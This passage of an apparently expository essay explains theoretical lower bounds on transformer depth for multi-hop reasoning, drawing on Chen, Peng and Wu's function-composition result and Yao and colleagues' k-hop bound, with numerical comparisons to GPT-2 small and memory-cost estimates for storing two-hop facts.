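Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved that some chains do need more layers, without assuming that any complexity classes differ. Their task is called $L$-sequential function composition. The prompt gives a starting value $z_0$, the functions $z_1$ to $z_L$, and further values $w_1$ to $w_{L-1}$. The model has to calculate

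$$i_1 = z_1(z_0), \qquad i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell, i_\ell) \quad \text{for } \ell = 1, \ldots, L-1$$

and output $i_L$. We can think of $i_\ell$ as an entity and $w_\ell$ as the choice of the next relation. The prompt lists each function as a table, beginning with the one that the model needs last. The starting value comes after the tables, and a single final token contains all the $w$ values.

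This layout makes the task difficult because the positions that hold the tables can't attend to the last token, which specifies the relations. The model therefore can't compute the relevant combinations at those positions in advance.

Let $H$ be the number of attention heads in each layer, $d$ the number of values each head handles, $p$ the number of bits per value, and $n$ the length of the prompt. Chen and colleagues proved that a model with $L$ layers cannot solve the $L$-step task if

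$$Hdp \leq n^{2^{-4L}}$$

A model with $L+1$ layers can solve the task with a size that grows only as a power of $\log n$, while a model with $L$ layers needs a size that grows as a power of $n$. A one-layer model can also solve it by writing out $L$ steps.

The proof treats the model as a group of players who each hold one part of the prompt. In every layer, players with later parts can question those with earlier parts, but each reply has a limited length. An earlier player also keeps no record of the questions, because no information flows from later positions to earlier ones. Chen and colleagues construct, layer by layer, a large set of possible tables that all produce the same replies. After $L$ layers, the last player has received identical information about two tables that require different answers, so it must get one of them wrong.

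The theorem proves a depth requirement, but only for prompts far longer than any used in practice. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer with 64 values each. At 16 bits per value, the product $Hdp$ is 12,288. For a two-layer model with these dimensions, the theorem applies only if the prompt has at least $12{,}288^{256}$ tokens, or about $10^{1047}$.

The result also depends on the one-way flow between positions. In an encoder, a transformer in which every position can read every other, a number of layers proportional to $\log L$ is enough for the same task, because the table positions can read the $w$ values and join neighboring steps early. Each step still depends on the result of the one before, so that dependency alone doesn't force a model to use one layer per step.

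For the same reason, the theorem does not settle whether TC0 differs from NC1. The proof relies on the one-way rule, which TC0 circuits lack. Chen and colleagues note that the best known lower bounds for these circuits are too weak to prove limits even on encoders.

### A bound for relations named before the entity

Yao and colleagues proved a bound for questions like the *Imagine* sentence, in which the relations come before the name. Consider a model with $L$ layers, $H$ heads, a width of $d$ and $p$ bits per number. If it answers all $k$-hop questions correctly, then

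$$L \geq \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

The theorem assumes that attention doesn't depend on which entity the question names, and that $k$ is at most the number of entities minus two. It also holds only for some sets of relations, since others allow shortcuts. The proof imagines that Alice knows the relations and Bob knows the name:

1. The relations come first, so Alice can calculate all the vectors at their positions without knowing the name.
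2. Bob has the last four tokens. At each of these, every head in every layer reads one weighted sum of Alice's vectors, which takes up at most $pd$ bits. The weights don't depend on the name, so Alice can send all the sums at once, using $4LpdH$ bits.
3. From these bits, Bob can find the answer for any name. The message must therefore identify the entire combined relation, from every possible name to its answer. If the chains can produce $M$ different combined relations, then $4LpdH \geq \log_2 M$.
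4. Two relations are enough to make $M$ large. One moves all the entities except one around a circle. The other sends one entity in the circle to the excluded entity, from which no relation leads away, and changes nothing else. Chains that never use the second relation twice in a row all have different effects, and there are at least $1.5^k$ of them. Since $\log_2 1.5$ is more than one half, $4LpdH$ must be greater than $k/2$, which gives the bound.

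GPT-2 small has a width of 768 and 12 heads. With 16-bit numbers, the denominator is

$$8 \times 16 \times 768 \times 12 = 1{,}179{,}648$$

The bound requires more than 12 layers only beyond about 14.2 million hops. Counting only the 64 values that each head actually passes on would lower this threshold to about 1.2 million hops, still far more than fit into the model's 1,024-token prompt. For two hops, the bound requires the number of layers, $L$, to be at least 0.0000017, which every transformer satisfies.

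Yao and colleagues found in their experiments that small models needed about one more layer than the number of hops, and they present this as support for the theorem. But the theorem's bound is too weak to explain a limit at three or four layers.

Growth in proportion to $k$ is compatible with the constructions that need only about $\log k$ layers, because the theorem applies under different conditions. It requires the number of entities to grow with $k$ while the width stays fixed, so the combined relation eventually contains too much information to pass on, whereas the chains of rearrangements always have five entities. The theorem also assumes that attention does not depend on the entity, while in the task of Sanford and colleagues the transformer can direct its attention according to what it has found so far. Yao and colleagues see no obvious way for such attention to help with their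 task, but they leave open whether the bound holds without this assumption.

The theorem also doesn't restrict the order of the hops. In the proof, Alice can combine all the relations before Bob supplies the name, and the only constraint is that the result must fit in her message. If the name comes first, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse", the argument no longer works in this form, because the positions of the relations can attend to the name.

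### Why these proofs don't cover the *Imagine* question

The lower bounds concern chains or prompts that grow without limit, whereas the *Imagine* question always has two hops. For a fixed collection of facts, a finite table can hold the answer to every two-hop question, and a constant-depth circuit can look up a row. This would be true even if TC0 and NC1 were different classes.

The hard cases also require relations with special properties. A chain of rearrangements of five objects can still produce any arrangement, however long it becomes. Natural relations often discard information, since many songs share a performer and many people share a birthplace. They also can't be applied in every order. For example, the "spouse" relation can't follow one that leads to a song. Either property can make shortcuts easier to find. A worst-case theorem does not rule out a model that uses these shortcuts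 and is right almost every time.

But the most important difference is where the facts are. Sanford and colleagues and Chen and colleagues allow the MLP of a single layer to compute any function of the vector at its position. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 proof likewise replaces such a calculation with a table. These assumptions make the limits more general, because a limit that applies to such powerful layers also applies to real ones. But they also remove the difficulty of two-hop questions, because once attention has brought "*Imagine*", "performer" and "spouse" together in one vector, a single idealized MLP could return "Yoko Ono".

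Depth is a constraint in these proofs because information has to move between positions, whereas in the "too late" argument it is a constraint because each layer contains only some of the facts. A theorem about the "too late" constraint would have to restrict what each layer can store, and none of these theorems does.

### The memory cost of skipping the bridge entity

Real layers have limited storage, and a model needs more of it to answer without the bridge entity. The invented world in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* has 2,000 entities and 20 relations, and its 40,000 single facts combine into 800,000 two-hop facts. A model that skips the bridge entity would have to store all 800,000, while chaining needs at most two copies of each single fact, one for each hop. That is 80,000 entries, a tenth as many.

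Identifying one of 2,000 entities takes about 11 bits. The table below compares the size of a plain list of answers with that of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters.

| Hops | Possible questions | Bits for a plain list | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 0.44 million | 0.004 |
| 2 | 800,000 | 8.8 million | 0.07 |
| 3 | 16 million | 175 million | 1.4 |
| 4 | 320 million | 3.5 billion | 28 |

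A list of all two-hop answers would need less than a tenth of a bit per parameter, so a small model could in principle hold it, though training may have trouble storing facts that efficiently. Chaining two hops therefore saves space but isn't necessary. A plain list of four-hop answers would need 28 bits per parameter, which is more than 16-bit parameters can hold.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition of serial depth leads to a similar distinction. They limit the size of the circuit because a large enough look-up table could otherwise replace almost any serial calculation. A table of two-hop answers stays within this limit because it has at most as many entries as the square of the number of single facts. For chains of unlimited length, a full table grows exponentially with the number of hops, so the limit excludes it.

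Even when a full table is too large, a model doesn't have to identify every bridge entity. It could store all the two-hop facts twice, in lower and in higher layers, and answer a four-hop question with two look-ups, skipping the first and third bridge entities. It would still have to identify the second before the final look-up, unless it had another shortcut or looked up the possible continuations in advance. Storing the facts twice would take 1.6 million entries, or about 0.14 bits per parameter of GPT-2 small.
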